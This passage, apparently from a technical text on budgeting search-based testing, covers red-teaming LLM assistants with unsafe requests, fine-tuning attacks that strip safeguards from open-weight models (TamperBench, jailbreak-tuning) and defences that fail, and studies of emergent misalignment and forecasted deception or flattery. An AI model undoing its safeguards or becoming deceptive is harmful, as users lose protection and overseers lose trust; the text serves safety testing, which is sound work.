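Repeated runs of MAP-Elites can differ widely. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran it three times on each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, with 200 rounds of 50 tests on a grid of 288 cells. For copyright violations by Gemma 4, the share of stored attacks that a judge model counted as harmful successes was 2.8% in two runs and 69.4% in the third. For cybercrime by Gemma 2, the shares were 11%, 50% and 81%. One run stored no attacks for one category of harm. A tester who ran the search only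 once could have reported either a serious weakness or almost none.

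## Dividing a fixed budget between breadth and depth

A test that explores a new region can't also refine a failure that the search has already found. In an evolutionary search, the two uses compete within a simple product:

$$\text{evaluations} = \text{population size}\times\text{generations}\times\text{repeats per candidate}.$$

A larger population covers more of the input space (breadth), and more generations improve the tests in it (depth). Repeating a test makes its score more reliable when results can vary between runs. With a fixed budget, increasing the population size, the number of generations or the number of repeats means reducing another of the three.

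### Two ways to spend 200 tests

Suppose a tester can run 200 drives in the two-region braking example and doesn't repeat any of them. The table compares a small population with a large one. Both searches use tournaments of two, and the random start counts as the first generation.

| | 10 candidates, 20 generations | 50 candidates, 4 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the random start includes a fast near miss | 40% | 92% |
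| Rounds of selection | 19 | 3 |
| Takeover time | 4.5 generations | 7.6 generations |
| Copies of the best candidate after three rounds | 57% of the population | 15% of the population |

According to the takeover formula, the small population converges after about a quarter of the budget and uses the rest on mutations of one candidate. The large population is still varied when the tests run out, but it has had only three rounds to improve on random drives.

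A tester can also start with a wide search and then narrow it, a strategy that *The Effects of Population Size on the Performance of BEAGLE* (2026) explores for genetic programming. Running 50 random drives followed by 15 generations of 10 again uses 200 drives. The ten best of the first 50 would include, on average, five mild failures and two or three near misses. But the mild failures would displace the near misses within about three generations, so the tester also needs a method that protects the near misses.

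Experiments don't agree on the best split. *Optimizing LLVM Pass Sequences with Shackleton* (2022), which searches for good orderings of a compiler's optimisation steps, compared two extreme settings in which population size multiplied by the number of generations was 2,000. A population of 200 over 10 generations improved the result by 5.25%, and a population of 10 over 200 generations improved it by 4.08%. *A diversity-enhanced genetic algorithm for efficient exploration of parameter spaces* (2024) found little difference between creating 61,075 children per generation and creating 350 at equal numbers of evaluations.

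Increasing breadth can also bring diminishing returns. *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (2026) varied the population from 6 to 20 candidates over eight rounds of evolution. Most of the gain in accuracy came between 6 and 10 candidates. Doubling the population from 10 to 20 raised usage from about 411,000 to 812,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process) but brought little further improvement.

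Repeats use up the budget just as quickly. If every drive runs twice, the small population gets 10 generations instead of 20. *AdaEva* (2026) studies this trade-off for algorithms written by language models, varying how many problems each candidate runs on. Running every candidate on the full set took 640 evaluations per generation, so a budget of 6,400 allowed ten generations. One problem per candidate gave the fastest progress on two benchmarks but the worst result on a third, scoring 0.20 when every other strategy scored above 0.33. The best number of problems per candidate depended on how consistent the candidates' rankings were across problems. *AdaEva* therefore gives most candidates a few evaluations and reserves larger numbers for a small group. A tester could similarly repeat only the drives that look dangerous.

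### An archive with 100 cells

An archive divides the budget further. If 200 tests land evenly at random in a grid of 100 cells, each cell gets two on average, but the chance that a given cell gets none is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{200}\approx 13\%.$$

Another 27% of cells get exactly one test, so about 40 of the 100 cells are either empty or hold a first attempt with no later attempt to improve it. Filling all 100 cells would take 519 tests on average, and more in practice, because mutated tests tend to land near their parents and some cells are harder to reach than others.

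With 200 tests, a grid of 12 cells would have about 17 tests per cell. Munshi and colleagues used a grid of 625 cells, with a budget of 24 queries per cell. In a grid that size, 200 tests would fill about 171 cells, most of them with a single test. At 24 tests per cell, 200 tests would be enough for only eight cells, so a tester with few tests has to decide which one or two differences matter most.

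### One long run or several short ones

Restarts divide the budget into separate runs. If a run of a given length finds the second failure region with probability $q$, at least one of $r$ independent runs finds it with probability $1-(1-q)^r$. Suppose one long run succeeds with probability 0.60, and the alternative is four runs, each a quarter as long.

| Chance for each short run | Chance for four short runs | Chance for one long run |
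|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.205 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

A quarter-length run would have the break-even chance of 0.205 if every test were equally likely to make the discovery, regardless of how many tests came before it. Restarts therefore help when a run makes most of its discoveries early and then stalls, but hurt when a run needs many tests before it is likely to discover anything.

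The two-region search has about a 20% chance of finding a severe failure after 120 tests, including the random start, and continuing to 960 tests adds little. Splitting the 960 tests into eight independent runs of 120 would raise the chance to about $1-0.8^8$, or 83%. But the tester would have to know when to stop each run, which depends on a region they haven't found yet.

Cantú-Paz and Goldberg (2003), in *Are Multiple Runs of Genetic Algorithms Better than One?*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about restarts. They consider problems made of $m$ independent parts, and measure a solution by the number of parts it gets right. Let $P_1$ be the chance that one large run gets a given part right, and $P_r$ the chance for each of $r$ smaller runs with the same total cost. The smaller runs can produce the better solution only if, approximately,

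$$P_1-P_r<\frac{\mu_r}{2\sqrt m},$$

where $\mu_r$ is the expected maximum of $r$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For four runs, $\mu_r$ is about 1.03. With 25 parts, each small run may get at most about 10 percentage points fewer of them right than the large run. With 400 parts, the limit is 2.6 points. In experiments on a simple 25-bit problem, the single large run won at every population size and number of runs they tried.

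This result assumes that the search has no mutation and can only recombine what its random start contains. A large population then has a clear advantage, because it can combine good parts that would otherwise be stuck in separate runs. The result also concerns the best single solution, so it doesn't show whether several runs would find more kinds of failure. Cantú-Paz and Goldberg say that restarts are favoured when a population is already so large that further growth barely improves the solution. They also cite experiments by Luke in which several short runs did better on two of three problems.

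Later measurements support runs of moderate length. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise programs that control a simulated steel-rolling mill. Half of the 52 runs found their best program by the fourth iteration. The researchers used these runs to calculate the expected outcome of many ways of dividing a budget. For budgets of 20 iterations or more, runs of 10 to 20 iterations came close to the best division, while runs of one iteration and runs of 30 did worse. At a budget of 20, however, two runs of 10 were not reliably better than one run of 20.

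A tester who doesn't know the right run length can vary it. The Luby schedule uses runs of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 units and so on. In simulations based on the steel-rolling data, this schedule with a unit of five iterations took 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations to reach a target as the best fixed length, which a tester wouldn't know beforehand. With a unit of one iteration, it took up to 2.8 times as many. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) describes a simpler rule that gives the first run a fixed share of the time and divides the rest in the same way. With a share of one half and 1,000 tests, the runs get 500, 250, 125 and so on.

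Passing results from one run to the next can raise the average while narrowing the search. In one of two Luby campaigns, Siboni and colleagues showed the language model the three best programs found so far before later runs. The median run improved from 34.4 to 43.2 points, but the best program scored 48.3, compared with 51.6 in the campaign without these examples. With only one campaign of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

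Another option is to start many short runs and continue only the most promising. *A Generic Bet-and-run Strategy for Speeding Up Traveling Salesperson* (2016) tested a version in which 40 runs each get 1% of the time and the best one gets the remaining 60%. This version beat a single long run on almost all instances of two well-known optimisation problems. The approach saves time when early scores predict final ones. They don't in the braking example, where the rule would usually continue a run that had found a mild failure (0.6) and abandon one that had found only near misses (0.5).

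The short runs can use different algorithms. In *How Sequential Algorithm Portfolios can Benefit Black Box Optimization*, Dinu, Vermetten and Doerr (2026) divided budgets among 20 algorithms on 24 standard test functions. The chosen mixtures closed more than 14% of the gap between the best single algorithm and an idealised upper limit. They chose the mixtures using recorded results on those same functions, and they present the figure as an estimate of what is possible rather than offering a method for new problems.

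### Parallel batches

Running tests in parallel shortens the search but doesn't reduce the number of tests it needs. At 1.2 minutes each, 200 test drives take four hours on one machine and 24 minutes in batches of ten on ten machines. The candidates in one generation don't depend on one another's results, so an evolutionary search with a population of ten loses nothing by running them at the same time. With 50 machines, the same search would leave 40 idle, which makes a larger population tempting even if it isn't the best use of 200 tests.

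Bayesian optimisation loses more from batching, because it could otherwise learn from each result before choosing the next test. If 200 tests are run in batches of ten, it updates its surrogate 20 times instead of 200, and it chooses all ten tests in a batch using only the results available before that batch. Without some correction, the acquisition rule would pick ten nearly identical inputs.

The search can correct for this by updating the uncertainty while tests are still running, because a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel doesn't need the scores to calculate its uncertainty. In the earlier one-input example, the mean plus one standard deviation is 1.27 at $x=3$ and 1.01 at $x=5$. Once a test at $x=2.5$ is under way, the standard deviation at $x=3$ drops and the sum there falls to 0.77, so $x=5$ is the better of the two for the next test in the batch. If the running test then scores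 0.9, the sum at $x=3$ rises to 1.09, against 1.04 at $x=5$, so a search that had waited for the result would have chosen $x=3$.

As a result, the search may be broader than the tester intended. This can be useful when the aim is to find a variety of failures, but a tester who needs to refine one failure gets less improvement from the same number of tests.

### How STELLAR-D pays for variety

The best direct evidence on the price of diversity in tests of language-model applications comes from STELLAR-D, the successor to *STELLAR*. Both breed combinations of features, such as the type of restaurant and the politeness of the request, and a language model turns each combination into a prompt. Sorokin and colleagues changed the search in two ways:

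- An archive stores failing prompts that are sufficiently unlike the ones already in it. The distance from a new prompt to the nearest stored one becomes an additional objective, so a prompt can survive because it is different as well as because it draws a bad answer.
- A repopulation step replaces the worst-scoring tests in the population, with the aim of removing tests that don't fail. STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random. A variant called STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each free place and keeps the one farthest from the archive, which the paper calls greedy replacement.

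The experiments cover five systems: language models answering unsafe requests, two navigation assistants, and two assistants that control car functions such as windows and seat heating. One assistant in each pair is an industrial system from BMW. Combining the systems with different underlying language models gives 18 configurations. Each method ran six times per configuration, for two hours per run, with a population of 20. Sorokin and colleagues report over one million tests in total, but their figures of about 900 tests per run and 48 days of execution imply 576 runs and roughly 520,000 tests.

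The table gives the average number of failures per run for four of the systems, averaged over their configurations. The last column shows the change from *STELLAR* to STELLAR-DS.

| System | *STELLAR* | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random testing | Change with greedy replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 207 | 115 | 120 | 77 | −42% |
| Navigation, open source | 136 | 89 | 91 | 50 | −33% |
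| Navigation, industrial | 196 | 143 | 147 | 125 | −25% |
| Car control, open source | 90 | 56 | 50 | 25 | −44% |

Diversified search found fewer failures than *STELLAR* in all 15 of these configurations. The largest drop was on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, from 155 failures to 39 with greedy replacement. On the industrial car-control system, the paper reports no significant difference between the guided methods, and guidance seems to have added little over random testing. STELLAR-D found 149 failures there, STELLAR-DS 147 and random testing 144.

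In places, the paper understates how many fewer failures STELLAR-D finds. It describes the differences on unsafe requests as not statistically relevant, and its conclusion calls the failure rates comparable. But on GPT-4o, *STELLAR* averaged 216 failures (±17) and STELLAR-D averaged 96 (±9), and six runs are enough to distinguish averages that far apart.

The next table gives each method's cluster coverage, the measure also used in the SimFusion study.

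| System | *STELLAR* | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 50% | 60% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open source | 75% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, industrial | 94% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open source | 47% | 47% | 50% | 54% |
| Car control, industrial | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Average | 72% | 77% | 78% | 78% |

STELLAR-DS had higher coverage than *STELLAR* in 17 of the 18 configurations and tied in the other. STELLAR-D was higher in 15, tied in two and slightly lower in one. The gain was largest on the open-source navigation assistant with GPT-4o, where greedy replacement raised coverage from 70% to 88%. The two kinds of replacement otherwise differed little, and their average coverage was one point apart.

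Random testing matched the best diversified search on variety of failures on average and beat it on two systems. STELLAR-DS found more failures than random testing at about the same variety: 55% more on unsafe requests, 83% more on open-source navigation and twice as many on open-source car control. But on open-source car control, a combinatorial method, which systematically covers combinations of four features, averaged 57 failures, slightly more than either diversified version, although it covered only 28% of the clusters.

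The coverage figures are also limited because they compare equal-sized random samples of failures. They don't show how many clusters each method reached in its full two hours, which is what most testers want to know. Sorokin and colleagues set the sample size by the method with the fewest failures in each configuration and repetition, to keep methods with more failures from having an advantage. An engineer who has time to read only 20 failures from each search should prefer a sample that covers more clusters. But on GPT-OSS-120B, *STELLAR* had about four times as many failures as STELLAR-DS, and its complete set could cover as many clusters or more.

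### Whether diversity is worth the price

STELLAR-DS gave up between a quarter and just under half of the failures on the four systems in the first table, in return for 3 to 11 points more coverage in equal samples. The argument that this is a good exchange has four premises:

1. The aim is to find distinct faults, not as many failures as possible.
2. A search guided only by scores keeps finding the same faults.
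3. The measure of difference that guides the search tracks real faults.
4. The budget is large enough to refine several kinds of failure.

If all four hold, a diversified search should give engineers more to repair than a search guided by scores alone. Each can fail.

Counting distinct faults treats them as equally important, which they rarely are. Sorokin and colleagues asked a BMW expert about the failures of the industrial navigation assistant in the original *STELLAR* study. He rated most types as highly severe but gave a low rating to cases in which the assistant announced a search and never performed it. Scoring inputs by their distance from an archive gives a new minor fault as much credit as a new severe one. A tester who worries mainly about one severe kind of failure may do better to search for it directly, with a score that reflects severity.

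The evidence that searches guided only by scores repeat themselves is mixed. In the original study, which compared complete sets of failures, *STELLAR*'s failure rate on unsafe requests was 2.2 times that of the best baseline, but it covered fewer clusters than random testing on four of six models, by as much as ten percentage points. This is good evidence of repetition. On the navigation assistants, it covered at least as many clusters as random testing in every comparison. When the researchers sorted the industrial assistant's failures into nine types, *STELLAR* had found between 48% and 91% of the examples of each type, and the simpler methods together had also found examples of all nine.

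The weakest point in the argument is the assumption that prompts farther apart expose different faults. STELLAR-D rewards differences between the texts of prompts. A request about lights and a request about windows are far apart in wording, but the assistant may ignore part of each for the same reason. An expert review of one industrial car-control configuration shows that clusters and faults can differ. The expert and the researchers merged related clusters and ended up with six types of failure, the most common of which was carrying out only part of a request. In the paper's examples of two other types, unrequested changes and false confirmations, the assistant gives the same answer to nearly the same request. Sorokin and colleagues don't say which methods found which types, so the review isn't evidence that diversification uncovered more of them.

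Some of the measured gain may also be an artifact of the clustering. The clusters come from embeddings of the prompts and answers, so a search that spreads out its prompts will tend to reach more clusters even if the underlying faults are the same. Grouping failures by the repair that fixes them, as in the cxxfilt study, would avoid this problem.

Suppose it takes 40 tests to turn a promising near miss into a failure. A budget of 200 tests can then refine five near misses. If a diversified search divides the tests equally among 20, each gets ten and the search may find no failures. The number of near misses a search should pursue therefore depends on how many tests each one takes to refine, which the tester can estimate only from earlier searches or the first part of the current one. When failures are common, as with the industrial car-control assistant, random testing finds many and a complicated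 search adds little.

The argument is strongest when failures take few tests to find, engineers can examine only a small number of them, and the features that guide the search come from known causes of failure. It is weakest before the search has found any failures.

### What a fair comparison requires

Studies that compare a broad search with a narrow one can easily favour either, depending on which resources they count. Counting only the tests run on the system often leaves out too much. Suppose that writing a prompt takes 2 seconds and running and judging a test takes 5. A method that writes ten prompts and tests only the most unusual one needs 25 seconds per test, or 5,000 seconds for 200 tests. Random testing, which writes one prompt per test, could run 714 tests in that time, so comparing the methods at 200 tests each would hide most of the time spent on finding diverse prompts.

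Total cost should include:

- every run of the system under test, including repeats
- calls to models that write or judge prompts
- training a surrogate or an attacker, and collecting its training data
- trial runs used to choose the settings.

Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor has a smaller advantage when training and its data are counted. Counted the same way, SimFusion is at a disadvantage if a tester runs only one search. STELLAR-D's archive threshold came from preliminary experiments with values between 0 and 1, and those experiments are also part of the effort of developing the method.

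A time limit automatically includes most of this overhead, but the response times of cloud-based language models can vary widely. Sorokin and colleagues found so much variation that they repeated runs with unusually slow tests and excluded models that consistently took more than 10 seconds per request. Reporting both time and number of tests lets readers see whether a method won because it chose better tests or because the server was faster.

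A limit on generations is worse than either. *Beyond Speedups* (2026) tested populations from 16 to 8,192 on a graphics processor, first with a limit of 100 generations and then with a limit of 30 seconds. At 100 generations, the largest population creates 512 times as many candidates as the smallest. A graphics processor evaluates many candidates at once, so a large population may take little extra time. On a driving simulator that runs one test at a time, the largest population would take 512 times as long as the smallest.

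The narrow search also needs a sensible stopping rule. *COCO* (2016), a procedure for benchmarking optimisation algorithms, treats the stopping rule as part of the algorithm and encourages independent restarts. A score-guided search that converges after 120 tests and then repeats itself for another 840 is a weak baseline for a diversified search. The same algorithm with eight restarts is a better baseline, because comparing it with the diversified search shows whether the archive adds anything that restarts don't.

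Each comparison needs repeated runs, and six per method may not be enough. If one method finds a rare failure mode in 60% of runs and another in 40%, the second will find it at least as often as the first in about a third of studies of that size. Comparing average failure counts usually takes fewer runs than comparing rates of rare discoveries, so a study can have enough runs to show which method finds more failures but too few to show which finds more kinds.

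The best search method can change with the budget. *Offspring Population Size Matters when Comparing Evolutionary Algorithms with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates* (2019) found that one algorithm was best up to about 2,590 generations, another from 2,950 to 5,615, and a third after that. Similarly, a score-guided search may be ahead after 100 tests, while a diversified search is still filling its archive, but behind after 1,000. Since a search records every test in order, researchers can report how many failures and failure modes it had found after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 tests without running more tests. A tester who can run only 200 tests can then look up the result for that budget.

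## Searching over training configurations

When each test requires fine-tuning a model and then evaluating it, the budget falls from hundreds or thousands of tests to tens. That is too few to evolve a population over many generations or fill a grid with 100 cells.

The settings are also harder to search than the three numbers in the braking example. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, can take any value in a range. Other settings, such as the format of the training prompts, are choices between options with no natural order. The result also depends on the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and other random details of a run, so the same configuration can produce a safe model with one seed and an unsafe model with another.

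Each trained model is also a new system under test, with its own space of prompts. Searching 1,000 prompts in each of 40 trials would require 40,000 answers. Testing all 40 models on the same 300 prompts, then running the full search only on the worst three, would require 15,000. However, this plan would skip the full search for any model whose failure the 300 prompts don't reveal.

### TamperBench

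*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a large search of this kind on 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five were versions with added defences. The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Six train the model on harmful examples, and two train it on harmless text to test whether this accidentally weakens its safeguards. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of a prompt without changing its parameters.

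Eight of the nine attacks got 40 trials on each model, for a total of 6,720 training runs. The optimisation program Optuna chose the configurations. After each run, the trained model was scored on StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro. StrongREJECT rates the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing the answers are. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, measures general ability, here with 560 questions.

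The ninth attack runs a search inside each trial, optimising the altered representation during the evaluation. This made one run take seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so the researchers used one fixed configuration for it.

For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while reducing general ability by no more than 10%. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, though one of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, already scored 0.64 before any tampering. The most harmful attack for 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful requests worded like a jailbreak. It averaged 0.84, only slightly above the 0.82 and 0.81 of ordinary harmful fine-tuning. In smaller searches of 30 trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.93.

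### How the program picks the next configuration

Hossain and colleagues describe the search as Bayesian optimisation but don't name the sampling method. Optuna's default is the *tree-structured Parzen estimator*, which suits mixed settings. A Gaussian process needs a distance between configurations, and it isn't obvious how far apart two prompt formats are. The Parzen estimator instead compares the settings of the best trials with those of the rest:

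1. Run some random trials.
2. Divide the trials so far into a small group with the best scores and a larger group with all the others.
3. Estimate how common each setting is in the two groups, $p_{\text{best}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{rest}}(x)$.
4. Draw candidates from $p_{\text{best}}$ and run the one with the largest ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{best}}(x)}{p_{\text{rest}}(x)}.$$

Suppose 5 of 20 trials count as the best. Prompt format A appears in 4 of those 5 and in 6 of the other 15, so its ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2. Format B appears in 1 of the 5 and 9 of the 15, so its ratio is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. The next trial will probably use format A. Real programs smooth these counts so that an option with no successes yet still has a chance. For a numerical setting, the method places a small bell curve on each tested value and adds the curves. "Tree-structured" refers to settings that exist only after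 another choice. For example, a run has an adapter size only if it trains an adapter (a small set of extra parameters) instead of the full model.

In its basic form, the method treats each setting separately, so it can miss two settings that work only in combination. Forty trials also provide little data, since the TamperBench attacks that use adapters have 144 combinations of settings even without counting the learning rate.

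Random choice does fairly well at this scale. Forty random configurations have an 87% chance of including one from the best 5% of the space and a 33% chance of including one from the best 1%. Hossain and colleagues show how much harm 40 trials can uncover, but they don't compare their search with random choice, so their results don't show how much the sampler contributed.

The limits of the search space can matter more than the sampler. In a side experiment on one model, letting the search choose among more optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, left the best harmfulness score at about 0.63. Giving the attack more harmful examples instead raised it to about 0.70. The main search keeps the training data for each attack fixed, so its "worst case" applies only to that data.

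### The limit on lost ability

A search that maximises only harmfulness can produce a broken model. Full fine-tuning with the most harmful configuration cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Guessing among the ten options would score about 10%. Such a model does not refuse harmful requests but may no longer be capable of helping with them. Hossain and colleagues therefore discard every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original ability score, and report the most harmful of the rest.

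The researchers apply this limit on lost ability only after the search, so the sampler can use many trials on configurations that maximise harmfulness but ruin the model, and these are then discarded. If only 10 of 40 trials pass, the reported score is the best of those 10, so a model that loses its ability easily may look more resistant than it is. Two of the Qwen models became noticeably more harmful when the researchers relaxed the limit to 20%. A search that penalised lost ability from the start would probably waste fewer runs.

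The limit is also close to the measurement error, so a configuration near the limit can pass or fail by chance. For a model that answers 45% of the questions correctly, a 10% loss is 4.5 percentage points, and the standard error of a score on 560 questions is about 2.1 points.

### Defences against a searched attack

Earlier studies of tamper resistance used different attacks, measures and settings. Many reported that a defence survived thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

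Their own experiments show a similar gap. To check that they had implemented a defence called Booster correctly, they ran a single fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B, and Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.18 to 0.03. In the full search on two newer models, Booster and three other defences changed the average score for malicious attacks by no more than 0.04.

The search was probably not the only reason. The researchers also ran a weakened attack, with shorter training and mostly harmless data, and searched its settings just as thoroughly. They tuned Booster against the worst configuration they found, then searched the attack's settings again. With the tuned settings, Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, no version of Booster or of the other defence they tuned kept the score below 0.82. A defence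 can therefore withstand a thorough search of weak attacks and still fail against strong ones, so anyone claiming tamper resistance needs to state the range of attacks the claim covers.

A defence called TAR looked better, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In the version its developers released, the worst score was 0.12 lower than without the defence. Under a second automatic judge, malicious attacks averaged 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. But TAR had already reduced the model's ability from about 45% to 18%, so part of its apparent safety could come from weaker answers. Two other defences left the Llama models with ability scores of 7% to 9% before any attack. The 10% limit is meaningless at that level because a model that guesses at random would pass it.

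Another way to score a defence is by how much training an attacker needs to undo it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained small models from scratch on text without medical documents, and at regular intervals also trained them to predict some of the removed documents badly. The attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical papers, using whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model, 20 times as many as a model defended by filtering alone. That is still only about 0.01% of the text used in the original training.

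### Stopping unpromising runs early

*Successive halving* saves training by stopping the least promising runs early. For a tester looking for failures, those are the runs that look least harmful. Suppose the tester has 16 configurations and a full run takes 16 units of training. All 16 configurations train for one unit, the eight that look most harmful continue to two units, the top four of those continue to four units, and so on.

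| Training per run so far | Runs still going | Extra training in this round | Runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 16 | 16 units | 8 |
| 2 units | 8 | 8 units | 4 |
| 4 units | 4 | 8 units | 2 |
| 8 units | 2 | 8 units | 1 |
| 16 units | 1 | 8 units | – |

The total is 48 units, compared with 256 for 16 full runs, a saving of 81%. But the method needs 31 evaluations instead of 16. If each evaluation takes as long as four units of training, the totals become 172 and 320, and the saving drops to 46%.

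Like the bet-and-run strategy, halving works only if early scores predict final ones. It tends to favour high learning rates, because models trained with them change fastest. It also misses behaviour that appears only late in training.

### Misbehaviour that appears late

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide data on how late a failure can appear. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two random seeds each. Each trained model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge model scored each of the 720 completions from 0 to 10.

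The table shows the five models that became significantly more misaligned in at least one run. The difference is the gap in average score between the secure and insecure versions. The last clean step, out of 40, is the step at which the last copy with no significant gap was saved.

| Model | Difference, seed 100 | Difference, seed 200 | Last clean step, seed 100 | Last clean step, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
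| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | – | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | – | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | – | 32 |

With 16 runs of 40 steps each, successive halving would make cuts at steps 2.5, 5, 10 and 20, and the first two would remove 12 runs. All seven misaligned runs still had a clean copy at step 8 or later. If one of the 16 configurations would eventually misbehave but looks like the others until step 8, it has a 25% chance of surviving those two cuts. In four of the seven misaligned runs, the last clean step came after step 20, when halving would already have chosen its single survivor. A run that looks ordinary for that long has a 1 in 16 chance of being chosen. The chances are worse if other configurations misbehave mildly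 early on and take the available places, as the mild failures did in the two-region example.

A tester can protect against this by finishing a few of the discarded runs. Two such runs, chosen at random after the first cut, add 30 units to the 48 and raise the chance of catching the late failure from 6% to at most 20%. That is still low, so a tester who suspects late failures may do better by running fewer configurations to full length.

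Some failures appear early. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and none had a clean copy after step 4. They attribute the difference from insecure code to subject matter, since bad medical advice is much closer to questions about safety and harm. On the medical data, halving would have had a signal to use by its second cut.

"Clean" means only that the researchers found no significant difference on neutral prompts. They later gave two of the models hostile or code-related instructions. Under three of these instructions, a Qwen3-235B model stopped at a clean step gave 43% to 48% misaligned answers, almost as many as the fully trained model (52% to 53%) and far more than the version trained on secure code (21% to 27%). Much of the change had evidently happened before it was detectable with neutral prompts. The DeepSeek-V3.1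 model stopped early was generally closer to its secure-code version. A better set of prompts might therefore let halving detect some "late" failures in time.

### Seeds, learning rates and smaller models

A study using only seed 100 would have found two misaligned models, while one using only seed 200 would have found five. These counts overstate the difference between the seeds, because Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance with seed 100 ($p=0.051$). Even so, a safe result from one seed is weak evidence that a configuration is safe.

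As with simulated drives, repeating only the few most harmful configurations with new seeds usually takes less compute than running every configuration twice. The repeats also correct for luck in the selection. If 40 configurations were equally harmful and their scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would on average be about 0.04 above the true value. TamperBench reports the highest single trial, and some of its differences between defences are that small. But luck inflates the scores of both defended and undefended models, so it affects comparisons less than the scores themselves.

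The learning rate can determine whether a failure appears. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't stop GPT-4o's training early and instead reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default. The gap between the secure and insecure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. They tried only one reduced rate on one model, which isn't enough to show at what rate the risk begins.

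A tester might also save money by searching on a small model and repeating only the worst configurations on a large one, but this can miss failures that appear only in larger models. In this study, no open model below 200 billion parameters was misaligned with both seeds, so a pilot on 8-billion-parameter models would have found nothing to repeat. The evidence linking size to misalignment comes from very few large models, but one such case is enough to make small pilots a poor basis for declaring a configuration safe.

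### Forecasting failures from the data

A tester who can predict the result of a training run may not need to run it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a dataset whether training on it would cause a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. The answer is "yes" if the trained model chooses the bad option in multiple-choice tests significantly more often than it did before training, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would explain.

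Their forecaster combines four numbers:

- $\alpha$, how often this failure mode appeared in earlier training runs
- $\gamma$, a language model's rating of how coherently the data pushes toward this failure mode
- $B$, the highest such rating across all failure modes
- $b$, how often the target model already chooses the bad option.

A logistic regression turns them into a probability:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1\alpha+w_2\gamma+w_3B+w_4b)}}.$$

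The regression depends mostly on $B$, so data that pushes strongly toward one kind of misbehaviour also suggests a higher risk of the others. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights on 12 weaker models and tested the forecaster on five stronger ones with new datasets. The failure predictors for driving agents similarly learned from weaker versions of the agents.

Given one case in which the misbehaviour appeared and one in which it didn't, the forecaster ranked the first higher 80% of the time (an AUROC of 0.801). Current language models that just read a sample of the data and gave a probability ranked the pair correctly 48% to 65% of the time. The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes. Its mean squared error (Brier score) was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for a constant forecast of 22%, which is about how often misbehaviour appeared in the original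 test cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked cases nearly as well but scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

This accuracy is modestly useful to a tester choosing what to train first. Suppose the forecaster is right 69.7% of the time for both failures and non-failures. Among 100 cases with 22 real failures, it would flag about 39 cases, including 15 of the failures, and miss the other seven. Testing the flagged cases first would raise the share of tests that find a failure from 22% to about 39%.

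The accuracy is also less certain than the published AUROC error range of 0.774 to 0.827 suggests, because that range treats the 426 test cases as independent. They come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, and six of the nine datasets are variants of one collection of conversations. However, random divisions of the models and datasets into training and test sets gave similar results.

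The benchmark used a single training recipe for each model, so the forecaster predicts the effect of the data, not of the learning rate or the length of training. It would give the same forecast for all 40 trials of a given model and attack in TamperBench. It could help a tester choose datasets, but searching the other settings would still require training runs.

### Models that pass the standard questions

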